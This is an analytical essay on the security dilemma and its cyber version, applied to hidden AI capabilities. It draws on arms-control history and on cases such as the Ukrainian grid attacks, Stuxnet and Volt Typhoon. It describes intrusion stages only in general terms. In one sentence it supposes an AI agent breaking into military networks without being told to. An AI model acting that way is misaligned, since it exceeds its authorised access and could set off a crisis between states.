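# The Cybersecurity Dilemma as a Precedent for AI Capabilities That Rivals Cannot Observe

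## The security dilemma and weapons that can be counted

In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe, so both can end up worse off even though neither wants conflict. Scholars have used the idea since the early 1950s to explain arms races and some wars, mostly thinking of weapons that outsiders could see, such as battleships, tanks and missile silos. In 2017 the scholar Ben Buchanan extended it to hacking, because states break into each other's networks partly to defend themselves, and called this the cybersecurity dilemma. Artificial intelligence may pose a similar problem, since a government can see only part of what a rival's AI systems can do. How far the experience with hacking applies to AI depends on how the older dilemma works and on what rivals gained when they could count each other's weapons.

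### Where the idea comes from

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the problem to anarchy, meaning that groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group fears being attacked or dominated, so it acquires power. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. The accumulation of power can start without greed, and it continues because no group ever feels entirely safe.

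The historian Herbert Butterfield had nearly the same idea at the same time. Booth and Wheeler (2008) compare the two men in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*. Herz saw a structure of conflict in which groups must "kill or perish", while Butterfield saw a failure of imagination, in which people who know their own motives are peaceful cannot enter into the fear that others have of them. Butterfield offered no hope that statesmen would overcome this failure. Herz thought they could, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of his work. He believed two adversaries could each come to see the other's hostile conduct as a defensive response to their own. Better information about a rival is therefore much more useful if Herz was right than if Butterfield was.

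Later writers, including Buchanan, mostly build on the political scientist Robert Jervis's version of the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) begins with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign colonies. When Germany built a battle fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British tended to forget that German trade and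 colonies were already at the mercy of the Royal Navy.

That sort of blindness makes the dilemma worse. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. A government that reasons this way treats the other side's alarm as evidence of guilt and arms further. The result can be a spiral in which each side sees the other's precautions as hostile and responds with more of its own.

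How quickly a state reacts depends on what it stands to lose by waiting. Jervis borrows Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together eat well, but one who runs off after a rabbit leaves the rest with nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may chase the rabbit for fear that another will do so first. A state that could not survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack will act on the first ambiguous sign, while a more secure state can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed about how secure the United States was when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

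Not every rival acts out of fear. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake of underestimating an aggressor. British leaders, convinced that misunderstanding had caused the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### Two variables and four situations

The dilemma is more severe in some periods than in others, and Jervis attributes the difference to two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier or cheaper. It involves both money and timing.

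One part of the balance between attack and defence is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. To illustrate Jervis's reasoning, suppose fifty cents is enough. An extra $100 million on one side then requires $50 million on the other, which requires at most $25 million in reply, and the total increase levels off at about $200 million. If the defender needs two dollars for every one, each reply is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. The other part is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow, which governs how dangerous a crisis is. Leaders act on what they believe about both. Bismarck's short, easy wars had persuaded the European powers that attackers had the advantage, and in 1914 they rushed to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

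Distinguishability, the other variable, is how well an observer can tell defensive capabilities or actions from offensive ones. Fortresses are easy to classify because they cannot occupy a neighbour's land. The broad gauge of the Russian railways is also an easy case, since it complicated supply for any attacker, including Russia. Most weapons are harder to classify. Tanks led the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940, but a concentrated French armoured reserve would have been the best means of cutting it off. Even missile defence can be ambiguous. Booth and Wheeler recall that the George W. Bush administration presented it as protection against Iran and North Korea, while critics pointed out that it could also cover an American first strike.

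Jervis concedes that no simple definition separates offensive from defensive weapons, but he thinks observers can often judge whether a weapon is more useful in attack. He adds that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, which gives observers reason to suspect any weapon a state must hide in order to use. Where observers can tell the difference, peaceful states recognise one another and get a warning when another state starts to buy offensive weapons.

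Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma operates, but states may still find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch closely | Doubly stable |

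Jervis finds no case that fits the top left-hand cell completely, though Europe before 1914 comes close. Its leaders believed that attacking gave an advantage, and they saw little difference between an army meant for defence and one meant for attack. Most historical cases belong in the top right-hand cell. Fortifications and obstacles usually favoured the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also be used to attack.

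Jervis has to invent a case for the bottom left. Both superpowers rely on submarine-launched missiles, which are poor weapons against other submarines, but techniques for hunting submarines have become very effective. A state could then show restraint by not building antisubmarine forces, and building them would badly frighten the other side. Without those effective techniques and the belief that a nuclear war could stay limited, the same two fleets would belong at the bottom right.

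His historical example of that last, safest situation is Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, as it would have been if its leaders had understood their own technology. Europe in those years is also his example of the worst case, because its governments misunderstood weapons that were in plain view.

### What counting does for rivals

Dreadnoughts, the all-big-gun battleships that Britain introduced in 1906, were easy to count. They were enormous and took two years or more to build, and legislatures approved the funding in public. Britain and Germany could therefore each estimate how many the other would have some years ahead, and plan their own building around that.

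States could also infer a rival's intentions from the number of weapons it sought. Under the Washington agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. In Jervis's interpretation, this would leave Japan too weak to beat the American fleet far from Japan but strong enough to resist it near home. By 1930 the two governments were arguing over whether Japan's heavy cruiser fleet should be 60 or 70 per cent the size of the American one. A Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference made an American attack possible, so American insistence on the lower ratio looked like a wish to keep that option.

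Nuclear arms control relied on counting more than any naval treaty had. The series of agreements between Washington and Moscow began with SALT I in 1972 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that counting was feasible because missile silos are large and stay where they are, so an outsider can observe them, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. SALT I accordingly limited launchers, which satellites could photograph, and the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellites cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, so the START treaty of 1991 added on-site inspections and regular exchanges of data.

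New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010, worked the same way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists its limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers, deployed or not

Each party told the other how many weapons it had and where they were, and inspectors could arrive at a base on short notice to check the declaration. Jervis had explained that such a system relieves a state's immediate worry and gives it warning, so it can put off arming against a danger that may never come. He also noted that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later.

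States found it harder to agree on limits they could not check from a distance. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven, because underground explosions could not always be distinguished from earthquakes on seismographs. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

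Even where counting weapons worked, it revealed little about their quality. SALT I capped launchers while engineers were learning to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, so the number of warheads could rise without breaking the cap. Counting also did not settle what a state intended. Jervis points out that land-based missiles can retaliate against cities or open a war by hitting the other side's missiles, and that a merely cautious state may want a great many of them.

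Governments also got the counts wrong. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that German yards were secretly building ahead of the published programme, and Parliament paid for eight new battleships in a year, but the feared German acceleration did not come. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles in place. Better observation corrected this error, but that is possible only when there is something to observe.

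The system of counting has largely lapsed. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the caps, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Data exchanges also stopped that year, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Without inspectors on the ground, estimates became less certain. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, quotes a finding that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

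New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits for another year, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, notes that Washington never replied. The United States wants China included in any new agreement, but China refuses. Analysts cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* warned that each side could load hundreds more warheads onto existing missiles within a few years.

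In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In mid-November, the American envoy to NATO said a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*). Days later, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by another Russian state outlet, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed at Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

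### Capabilities that nobody can count

With software, there is much less to photograph. A network is a set of computers that exchange data, and an intrusion is unauthorised entry into a network for any purpose. Intruders often get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software. An exploit is the code or technique that turns the flaw into access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. An implant is a program that intruders leave behind so that they can return, watch or do damage later.

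An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

Compute is the only one of these that resembles a missile silo, because it sits in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. An observer who sees the machinery still has to guess what it has produced.

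In *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of Buchanan's book, Kello (2017) writes that rivals used to have reliable information about each other's capabilities, even while they doubted each other's intentions, but that in cyberspace they often lack reliable information about either. The scares of 1909 and the late 1950s suggest that the earlier information was somewhat less reliable than this implies. Still, a British admiral who doubted the German figures could wait for the ships to be launched and count them. Does the dilemma become more dangerous if rivals can neither count a capability nor tell what it is for?

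## Why states enter foreign networks in peacetime

Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that two states that wish each other no harm but do not trust each other can end up intruding into each other's networks, even when nobody expects a war.

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* argues that a state has to enter a network long before it can attack it. The state also has to enter its rival's networks to defend its own as well as it can. The book adds that an intrusion into an important network threatens the owner whatever the intruder intended, so the owner may respond as though an attack were coming.

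Most of these operations are secret, so Buchanan relies on leaks, official statements and the work of investigators. Many of the leaks are files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, took from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Much of the technical detail comes from security companies that examined hacked computers. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a debate between Buchanan and reviewers of his book, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University pointed out that these companies sell protection and so have an interest in alarming people. Buchanan replied that competing companies often reach the same findings, and that many of the researchers work for universities or civil society groups and have nothing to sell. The Snowden files mostly describe what the United States and its partners did, so the book has better evidence of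 American motives than of Chinese or Russian ones.

### Access has to come first

In an interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan says that a state can do most of the preparation for a missile launch on its own territory, but much of the preparation for a cyberattack happens inside the target's systems. Attackers who want a particular effect on a particular network have to know which machines it contains and how people use them. They usually learn this by entering the network, then write or adapt their code to fit. Buchanan notes that this code is hard to use against a different target.

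*The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a reader's outline of the book, lists eight stages of an attack. The attackers choose a target, develop their tools and obtain permission. They get in, set up a channel for sending commands, and move from machine to machine to reach the ones that matter. Then they trigger the effect and confirm that it worked. They may also need to find a zero-day or reach computers that aren't connected to the internet, and they have to do all of this without being noticed.

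The power cut in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015 gives an idea of how long such an attack takes to prepare. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* reconstructs it from forensic reports and interviews with Ukrainian experts. Sandworm, a hacking group that investigators attribute to Russian military intelligence, sent emails with a malicious attachment to employees of Ukrainian energy companies on 12 May 2014, more than nineteen months before the power cut. The emails came from a Portuguese university's server and discussed Ukraine's railways, and somebody opened the attachment.

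That gave Sandworm access to office computers, which do not control electricity. It needed about five more months to reach the industrial control systems, where it exploited a flaw in the software that staff use to operate equipment from a screen. The intruders also had to find officials who could log in to the operating systems and steal their passwords, which took many months, according to E&E News' *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*. In the last and longest stage, Sandworm spent another fourteen months learning how to run the equipment.

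The intruders had to keep their access throughout this time, and they were lucky to keep it. Every company they hit had discovered the compromise months before the power cut, but none reported it or acted on it.

After nineteen months of work, Sandworm's operators carried out the attack in one afternoon, entering commands by hand from half past three. *Cyberattack on Critical Infrastructure* (Park and Walstrom, 2017) reports that the attack hit about 30 substations at three companies and left more than 200,000 customers without power. The attackers flooded the companies' telephone lines and, ninety minutes later, deleted the data on the affected computers to slow the repair. Staff switched to manual control and restored the supply within six hours. The attack reduced Ukraine's electricity consumption that day by about 0.015 per cent.

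A year later Sandworm tried to automate the operators' work. Its new malware switched circuits on and off rapidly to trigger an automatic safety mechanism that takes a substation off the grid. It could also disable the relays that protect machinery, and so in theory cause lasting damage. Just before midnight on 17 December 2016 it shut down a substation near Kyiv. Maschmeyer counts thirty-one months of preparation, starting from the emails of May 2014. Engineers had learned from the previous year and restored power in 75 minutes. Despite the long preparation, the more destructive part of the plan failed because the target's equipment read network addresses in reverse order and the hackers had entered them the usual way round.

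Attackers with less time to prepare face worse problems. In March 2014 Ukraine unexpectedly called a presidential election, which left hackers two or three months to prepare an attack on the election commission's computers. They disrupted the systems on 21 May, four days before the vote, but they had overlooked the commission's backups. The commission restored service before election day, and the count went ahead normally.

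Maschmeyer concludes that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, and that more of one usually means less of the others. NotPetya, which Sandworm released in 2017, fits this pattern. It took only six months to prepare and did enough damage to affect Ukraine's national income, but it spread by itself and hit many computers its makers had not targeted. A state can therefore cause a great deal of harm at fairly short notice, but making a specific system fail at a specific moment during a crisis is much harder to arrange.

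These timings are all about a decade old. AI models that find vulnerabilities may shorten the search for a way into a network, but Sandworm spent most of its nineteen months learning to use the equipment.

### Preparing for a war that may not come

The Ukrainian operations involved ordinary civilian infrastructure in a country whose language and technology the attackers knew well. The United States and Israel chose a harder target when they sabotaged Natanz, the Iranian plant that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. The programme was code-named Olympic Games. It began under George W. Bush, and Barack Obama accelerated it, according to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012). The computer worm it used became known as Stuxnet.

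The planners began by gathering information from inside the plant. In GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger describes a small program called a beacon, which went into Natanz, mapped the plant's electronics and sent the result to the NSA and its Israeli counterpart, Unit 8200. The mapping took months, according to the Iran Times. The two agencies designed the worm around what the beacon had found, and the Americans built a full-scale replica of the plant at their national laboratories to test the worm.

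How long the whole effort took depends on which version of the worm one counts. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that the worm's makers were working on an early version by November 2005 and that it was circulating by November 2007. This version closed valves inside the plant. Later ones manipulated the computers that controlled the centrifuges, making them spin out of control and destroy themselves. Maschmeyer puts the development time at five years.

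In the summer of 2010, a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz, and the world learned of it. Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, report some evidence that Israel had rushed out a version without testing it properly. They also credit the operation with destroying 1,000 centrifuges and temporarily disrupting production.

The beacon in Natanz was placed to prepare for an attack, but a plan that nobody carried out is more instructive about the security dilemma. Mazzetti and Sanger describe Nitro Zeus, a much larger American project to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid if talks over its nuclear programme failed and war followed.

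Nitro Zeus, an American plan for a cyberattack on Iran, originated in the Bush years but grew in 2009 and 2010. Obama's aides worried that Israel would bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the fighting, and they thought he had no credible military plan for that. At its height, the project involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. United States Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, would have carried out the attack, but the NSA first had to get into a vast number of Iranian networks and stay there. The planners had only a sketchy idea of how those networks fitted together. They also warned that power grids are easier to turn off than to turn back on, so civilians could have suffered badly.

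American intelligence agencies meanwhile prepared a separate, narrower attack on Fordo, an enrichment site inside a mountain. They planned to insert a worm that would destroy the circuits powering the centrifuges. Work accelerated in 2012 and 2013 as Iran filled the site with more than 3,000 machines. Iran slowed its enrichment during the negotiations, and the agencies set the plan aside. After the 2015 nuclear deal took effect, Washington shelved Nitro Zeus as well.

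No official document on Nitro Zeus is public. Documentary filmmakers learned of it from participants, and the *New York Times* confirmed the outline in its own interviews, while the White House and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, the United States placed implants across Iran for a war that its president was trying to avoid and that did not happen. This is prepositioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a network so that a state can disrupt it later. If Obama had waited for war to break out before ordering the implants, they would have arrived too late. A state that wants such an attack only as a last resort, or only as a deterrent, still has to break in during peacetime. Iran might not have recognised such a motive if it had found the implants.

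Buchanan also thinks that an intruder gives up little by breaking in early. Hackers can pause between stages for as long as they keep their access, whereas an army that has begun to mobilise is hard to stop. They can also reuse code and knowledge from one operation in the next, so starting early makes later operations easier. Slayton doubts that pausing is so easy. Access is hard to keep on systems with no internet connection, the risk of discovery grows with time, and the target may change its computers at any moment and make an exploit useless, perhaps without knowing it. These are good reasons for an intruder to act sooner than Buchanan suggests, but they do not make it safer to wait for a crisis before breaking in. An intruder who keeps losing access has to break in repeatedly, which means more peacetime intrusions.

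### Breaking in to defend

Generals would find this familiar, since weapons have always needed preparation. Buchanan's more original claim is that a state can enter a rival's network for purely defensive reasons. His main example comes from the Snowden files.

In the mid-2000s the NSA began using the name Byzantine Hades for a wide range of Chinese intrusions into American networks. EFF's *BYZANTINE HADES* (2015), an entry in the digital rights group's archive of leaked files, lists an NSA document on these intrusions that *Der Spiegel* published in January 2015. One group of the hackers had its own code name, Byzantine Candor. According to NSA slides described by the Washington Free Beacon, one of its methods was to send emails that led to a Facebook page. A victim who opened the page unwittingly gave the hackers remote control of the computer.

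As Buchanan tells it, the NSA staff who defend networks wanted better intelligence on Byzantine Candor, a Chinese hacking operation, and asked the agency's separate hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, for help. The unit got into machines that the Chinese were using as relays and watched their activity. It then traced that activity further back and penetrated five computers from which the Chinese launched their operations. The Free Beacon dates one such intrusion to late October 2009 and links the computer to the Third Department of the People's Liberation Army, China's equivalent of the NSA.

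The Americans found information on these computers about people the Chinese planned to target next, including biographies of senior White House officials and of government and defence contractor employees. They also found new hacking tools and their source code, and learned which exploits the group was using.

Defenders who stay at home can examine only what has already reached their networks, and only if they notice it. Inside the attacker's own computers they can learn much more:

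- the addresses from which the attacker sends commands, so that they can block traffic to and from them
- the malicious code, so that they can write rules for recognising it and search their own networks for earlier break-ins
- the likely targets and methods of entry, so that they can protect those first
- a zero-day that the attacker has not yet used, so that they can warn the software's maker

Advance knowledge of an attack is valuable to defenders because cyberattacks depend heavily on surprise. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, said that an attack is "very easy to defend against" for anyone who knows much about it.

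The NSA built systems to act on what it learned abroad. Code it placed on servers around the world could raise a warning when hostile activity passed by. Another part of the system could then interfere with the traffic, for instance by breaking the connection or redirecting it. On the networks the NSA protected at home, an automated system could block or slow incoming traffic. It could also let the attackers believe they had succeeded when their code had never reached its target.

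By 2011 the agency was using this automated system against 28 major categories of threat. According to its files, it foiled a Byzantine Hades attempt against four of the country's most senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These are the agency's own success stories, and it is unclear whether the warning about that attempt came from the five Chinese computers or another source. They are still good evidence that the NSA used foreign intelligence to block attacks, which is all Buchanan needs to show.

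A state can prevent many attacks by maintaining its own computers, without entering foreign networks. Slayton points out that, by Buchanan's own account, most successful intrusions use known vulnerabilities that the victims could in principle have repaired. But maintenance does less against a skilled state with new tools, and a large country has far more computers than its government can look after. About nine-tenths of the American power grid is in private hands, Buchanan told Defense One, and its owners seem to want neither more regulation nor a government presence in their networks. The NSA may well find it easier, then, to get into a Chinese hacker's computer than into an American power company's.

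Buchanan argues that other countries need to enter foreign networks for defense even more than the United States does. The United States has help from telecommunications companies and can watch much of the world's internet traffic as it passes, without breaking into anyone's computer. Canada has a similar system of more than 200 sensors around the world. A state without these advantages has to enter its rival's network to learn the same things. This is plausible, but it only explains why other states would have reason to do so. The detailed evidence still comes mainly from one agency, so it could be that only the United States has the skill to defend itself this way.

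A country would be safer if it could station a few soldiers in its rival's territory to watch for an invasion, but sending them would itself be an invasion. A network intrusion is closer to espionage, which governments resent but have long expected of one another. A cautious government can therefore treat an intrusion as a normal precaution, and American strategy later made a version of this practice official as "defend forward".

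### Motives other than cybersecurity

Buchanan defines the cybersecurity dilemma as one in which states intrude to protect their own cybersecurity. In Nye and colleagues' roundtable, Slayton objects that this is too narrow, because states care about their security in general and also break into networks to gain an economic, political or military advantage. Stuxnet was meant to keep Israel safe from an Iranian bomb, and it offered an alternative to the air strikes that some Israelis wanted, but it did not improve American or Israeli cybersecurity. Chinese industrial espionage is mainly for economic gain and does not protect Chinese computers either.

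She is right about the definition, but much of the argument still holds. A state needs early access to attack a network, whatever its reasons, so the lessons of Natanz and the Ukrainian grid apply. A state that breaks in for its general security can also create the security dilemma Jervis described. The Americans who worked on Nitro Zeus were preparing for a war they feared, and their work left Iran less able to defend itself. That dilemma had little to do with either country's cybersecurity.

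A broader view of security makes the overall effect harder to predict. Slayton cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argues that attacking armies depend more on command and communications than defending armies do. If so, disrupting networks would mostly hurt attacking armies, and cyber capabilities could ease the wider security dilemma. Nitro Zeus is a counterexample, since disabling Iran's air defences would have made Iran easier to bomb. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the two countries and their planned targets.

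Intrusions for gain fit Buchanan's argument less well. When a state breaks in to steal designs or get ahead, its victim is right to feel wronged and has not misunderstood the intrusion. Even Byzantine Candor fits the security dilemma only in part. The Americans broke into Chinese computers to defend themselves against hackers who were already stealing from them, and nothing in the case suggests that fear of American hacking had driven the Chinese to steal. The case shows that defensive intrusions happen, but not that two peaceful states frightened each other into them, and a more reassuring American policy might not have stopped the thefts.

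Motives also overlap within a single operation. The Nitro Zeus implants could monitor what Iran was doing and, if the president gave the order, attack its infrastructure.

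## Why a discovered intrusion does not reveal its purpose

The third part of Buchanan's argument is that any intrusion into an important network threatens its owner. An owner who discovers an intrusion can seldom find out what the intruder meant to do. If Iranian engineers had found an American implant in their power grid in 2011, they could have taken its code apart and still not known whether Washington was about to attack, was preparing for a war it hoped to avoid, or only wanted to watch.

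### One way in, several uses

A spy who wants to copy files from a network and a saboteur who wants to damage it both have to get in, obtain the administrators' passwords and keep a way to return. Buchanan gives the example of the attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino business. They needed no more access than a government needs to spy on a rival's plans. At that stage the spy and the saboteur differ only in what they intend to do next, and a reviewer notes in Modern War Institute's *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that intentions can change overnight.

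Unlike Jervis's fortress, which stays where it is, a defensive intrusion puts the defender inside someone else's network. Peters (2021), in *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, quotes Buchanan's point that even a state that had somehow satisfied itself that an intrusion was purely defensive would still have a potential adversary in its network. The adversary could prepare an attack from there, move on to other networks, or find out how much its victim knows about its own spying.

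An intrusion could also break something by accident. Edward Snowden has claimed that a spying operation went wrong in 2012 and cut Syria off from the internet. Buchanan told Defense One that the details are hard to verify, but he thinks the possibility of such an accident makes every intrusion more alarming.

The problem is older than computers. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, another reviewer in Nye and colleagues' roundtable, notes that a human agent can work as a spy one day and a saboteur the next. He agrees that the problem is especially severe in computer networks, but doubts that intrusions necessarily lead to escalation.

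Even an intruder who wants to be noticed may fail to convey the intrusion's purpose. In 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that, after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the Obama administration had approved an operation to put code into sensitive Russian systems. Officials said the operation was "designed to be detected by Moscow". Americans could see this as a warning that would deter further attacks. But Defense One observed that the Russians would see working implants that any later president could use to attack them, and might respond with defensive measures that threatened the United States.

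### What investigators can work out

Investigators usually start with which network the intruder entered. A defence contractor has designs worth stealing, while a small water company has few secrets, so an intruder who spends years in the water company's network probably wants something other than information. But many networks are useful for both spying and attack. A telephone company, for example, carries conversations a spy would want to hear and military traffic an attacker would want to cut off.

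In August 2026 American officials exposed a Chinese group called QTFY, which they said had been breaking into American networks since 2018. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy among the group's targets, along with utilities, telephone companies and hospitals. The officials called the operation espionage, but they had interpreted other Chinese intrusions into utilities as preparation for sabotage, so they cannot have judged its purpose from the type of target alone.

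The intruder's tools can be better evidence. Stuxnet's instructions for wrecking centrifuges are no use to a spy. But attackers often add such code only after studying the target. The earlier beacon at Natanz only mapped the plant, and a spy would also want that map. Some intruders use little code of their own. They log in with stolen passwords and use the administrative programs already on the computers, a practice known as living off the land.

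The theft of many documents suggests spying, although the intruder can keep the access and use it for something else later. Stolen passwords and network diagrams are ambiguous because spies and saboteurs both need them. If nothing seems to be missing, the intruder may have taken nothing, or may have deleted the records that would show the theft.

Knowing who the intruder is helps, but investigators who trace an intrusion to a country may still not know who ordered it. Nina Kollars, the third reviewer in the roundtable, notes that skilled hackers move in and out of government work, and that a state may direct an operation, encourage it or merely benefit from it. QTFY operated from a private front company in China, and its members included former soldiers.

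Evidence from a discovered intrusion cannot show what a government has decided to do with its access, or what it will decide later. When a journalist asked Ash Carter, Obama's last defence secretary, what Russian intruders in Pentagon networks had intended, Carter essentially replied that he did not know, but that the priority was to get them out as fast as possible. Buchanan expects officials in this position to judge the intrusion by how much they trust the other state, how important the network is and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general. Two governments could therefore find the same implant and reach opposite conclusions.

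### Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze

On 1 February 1998 somebody began breaking into unclassified American military computers. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise. Declassified files published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that the intruders got into at least 11 systems, and that the military detected intrusions or attempts at air force bases across the United States, at Pearl Harbor and on Okinawa.

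Circumstances pointed to Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had just closed three sites to weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Investigators found that the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the only gateways into Iraq. The computers they broke into handled logistics, administration and accounts, which the CIA director, George Tenet, later described as the core of the data needed to manage and deploy American forces. Officials feared that Iraqi hackers were preparing a crippling attack.

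They had no direct evidence of this. On 26 February, Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reported Pentagon officials as saying that nothing so far suggested an attempt to disrupt the deployments, although the timing had alarmed them. Investigators meanwhile obtained court orders to follow the trail through several countries and fed the intruders worthless files to keep them busy. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the trail ended at a house in Cloverdale, California.

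Two teenagers there had been working under the guidance of a young Israeli who called himself the Analyzer. Buchanan counts three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. CBS News carried a statement that the Israeli had acted out of curiosity and ego, not for money. The group had used a flaw that military administrators had known about since December but many had not fixed.

Solar Sunrise only partly supports Buchanan's argument. The officials misidentified the intruders, whereas in the cybersecurity dilemma a state misreads the motives of a rival it has identified. The case does show how easily officials in a crisis can see a hostile purpose in evidence that could point to a rival state, bored teenagers or, more recently, an AI agent that nobody told to break in.

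Officials discovered a larger set of intrusions, Moonlight Maze, soon afterwards, and this time they had a much better idea of who was responsible and why. Newsweek's *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyerwar'* reported that the intruders had taken vast quantities of data from the Defense and Energy departments, military contractors and universities. The suspects worked for the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Pentagon officials said flatly that this was a Russian intelligence effort to get American technology.

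Some officials were still alarmed despite knowing this. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, told colleagues, "We're in the middle of a cyberwar." According to Buchanan, Hamre told Congress the same thing, and Richard Clarke, a senior White House security official, called the intrusions pre-war reconnaissance. The Pentagon ordered all its employees to change their passwords, which it had never done before, but no attack followed.

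Officials also worried about what they had not found. The intruders had reached the deepest level of access on some systems, and Curt Weldon, a congressman who held classified hearings, said that after that "we're not certain where they went". The intruders disappeared from view on 14 May 1999. In November an NSA official said the government was still not sure whether they had left back doors, which are hidden ways of getting in again (Reuters, *Moscow Said To Withhold Full Help On Cyber-Blitz*, 1999). A back door would have been equally useful for more spying or for an attack.

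Some officials thought the alarm was excessive. John Gilligan directed information technology at the Energy Department, one of the victims. In the Los Angeles Times article *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, he argued that people usually overstated the danger, because a hacker would need a lot of inside information to shut down the electricity grid. The long preparation for the Ukrainian power cuts later supported this point. Hamre and Gilligan disagreed about how much more an intruder who could already spy on a system had to do before he could sabotage it.

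### Volt Typhoon

In a more recent case, investigators saw the intruders take little except passwords, and American officials concluded that they meant to do damage. The intruders were a group of Chinese state hackers, named Volt Typhoon by Microsoft, who have been entering infrastructure networks on Guam and the American mainland since mid-2021. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

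By February 2024 American agencies were more certain. In CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency joined the NSA and the FBI in stating with "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was prepositioning itself. They said that its targets and behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. Most of the victims provided communications, energy, transport or water, and some were small organisations. The agencies also described what the group did once it was inside:

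- It stayed in some networks for at least five years and did little there beyond learning how they worked.
- It repeatedly stole the file that holds every user's password in scrambled form. At one victim it probably took the file from three servers in four years.
- It tested whether manufacturers' default passwords would open the systems that run physical equipment.
- In one confirmed case it had entered a control system and was in a position to move to a second.

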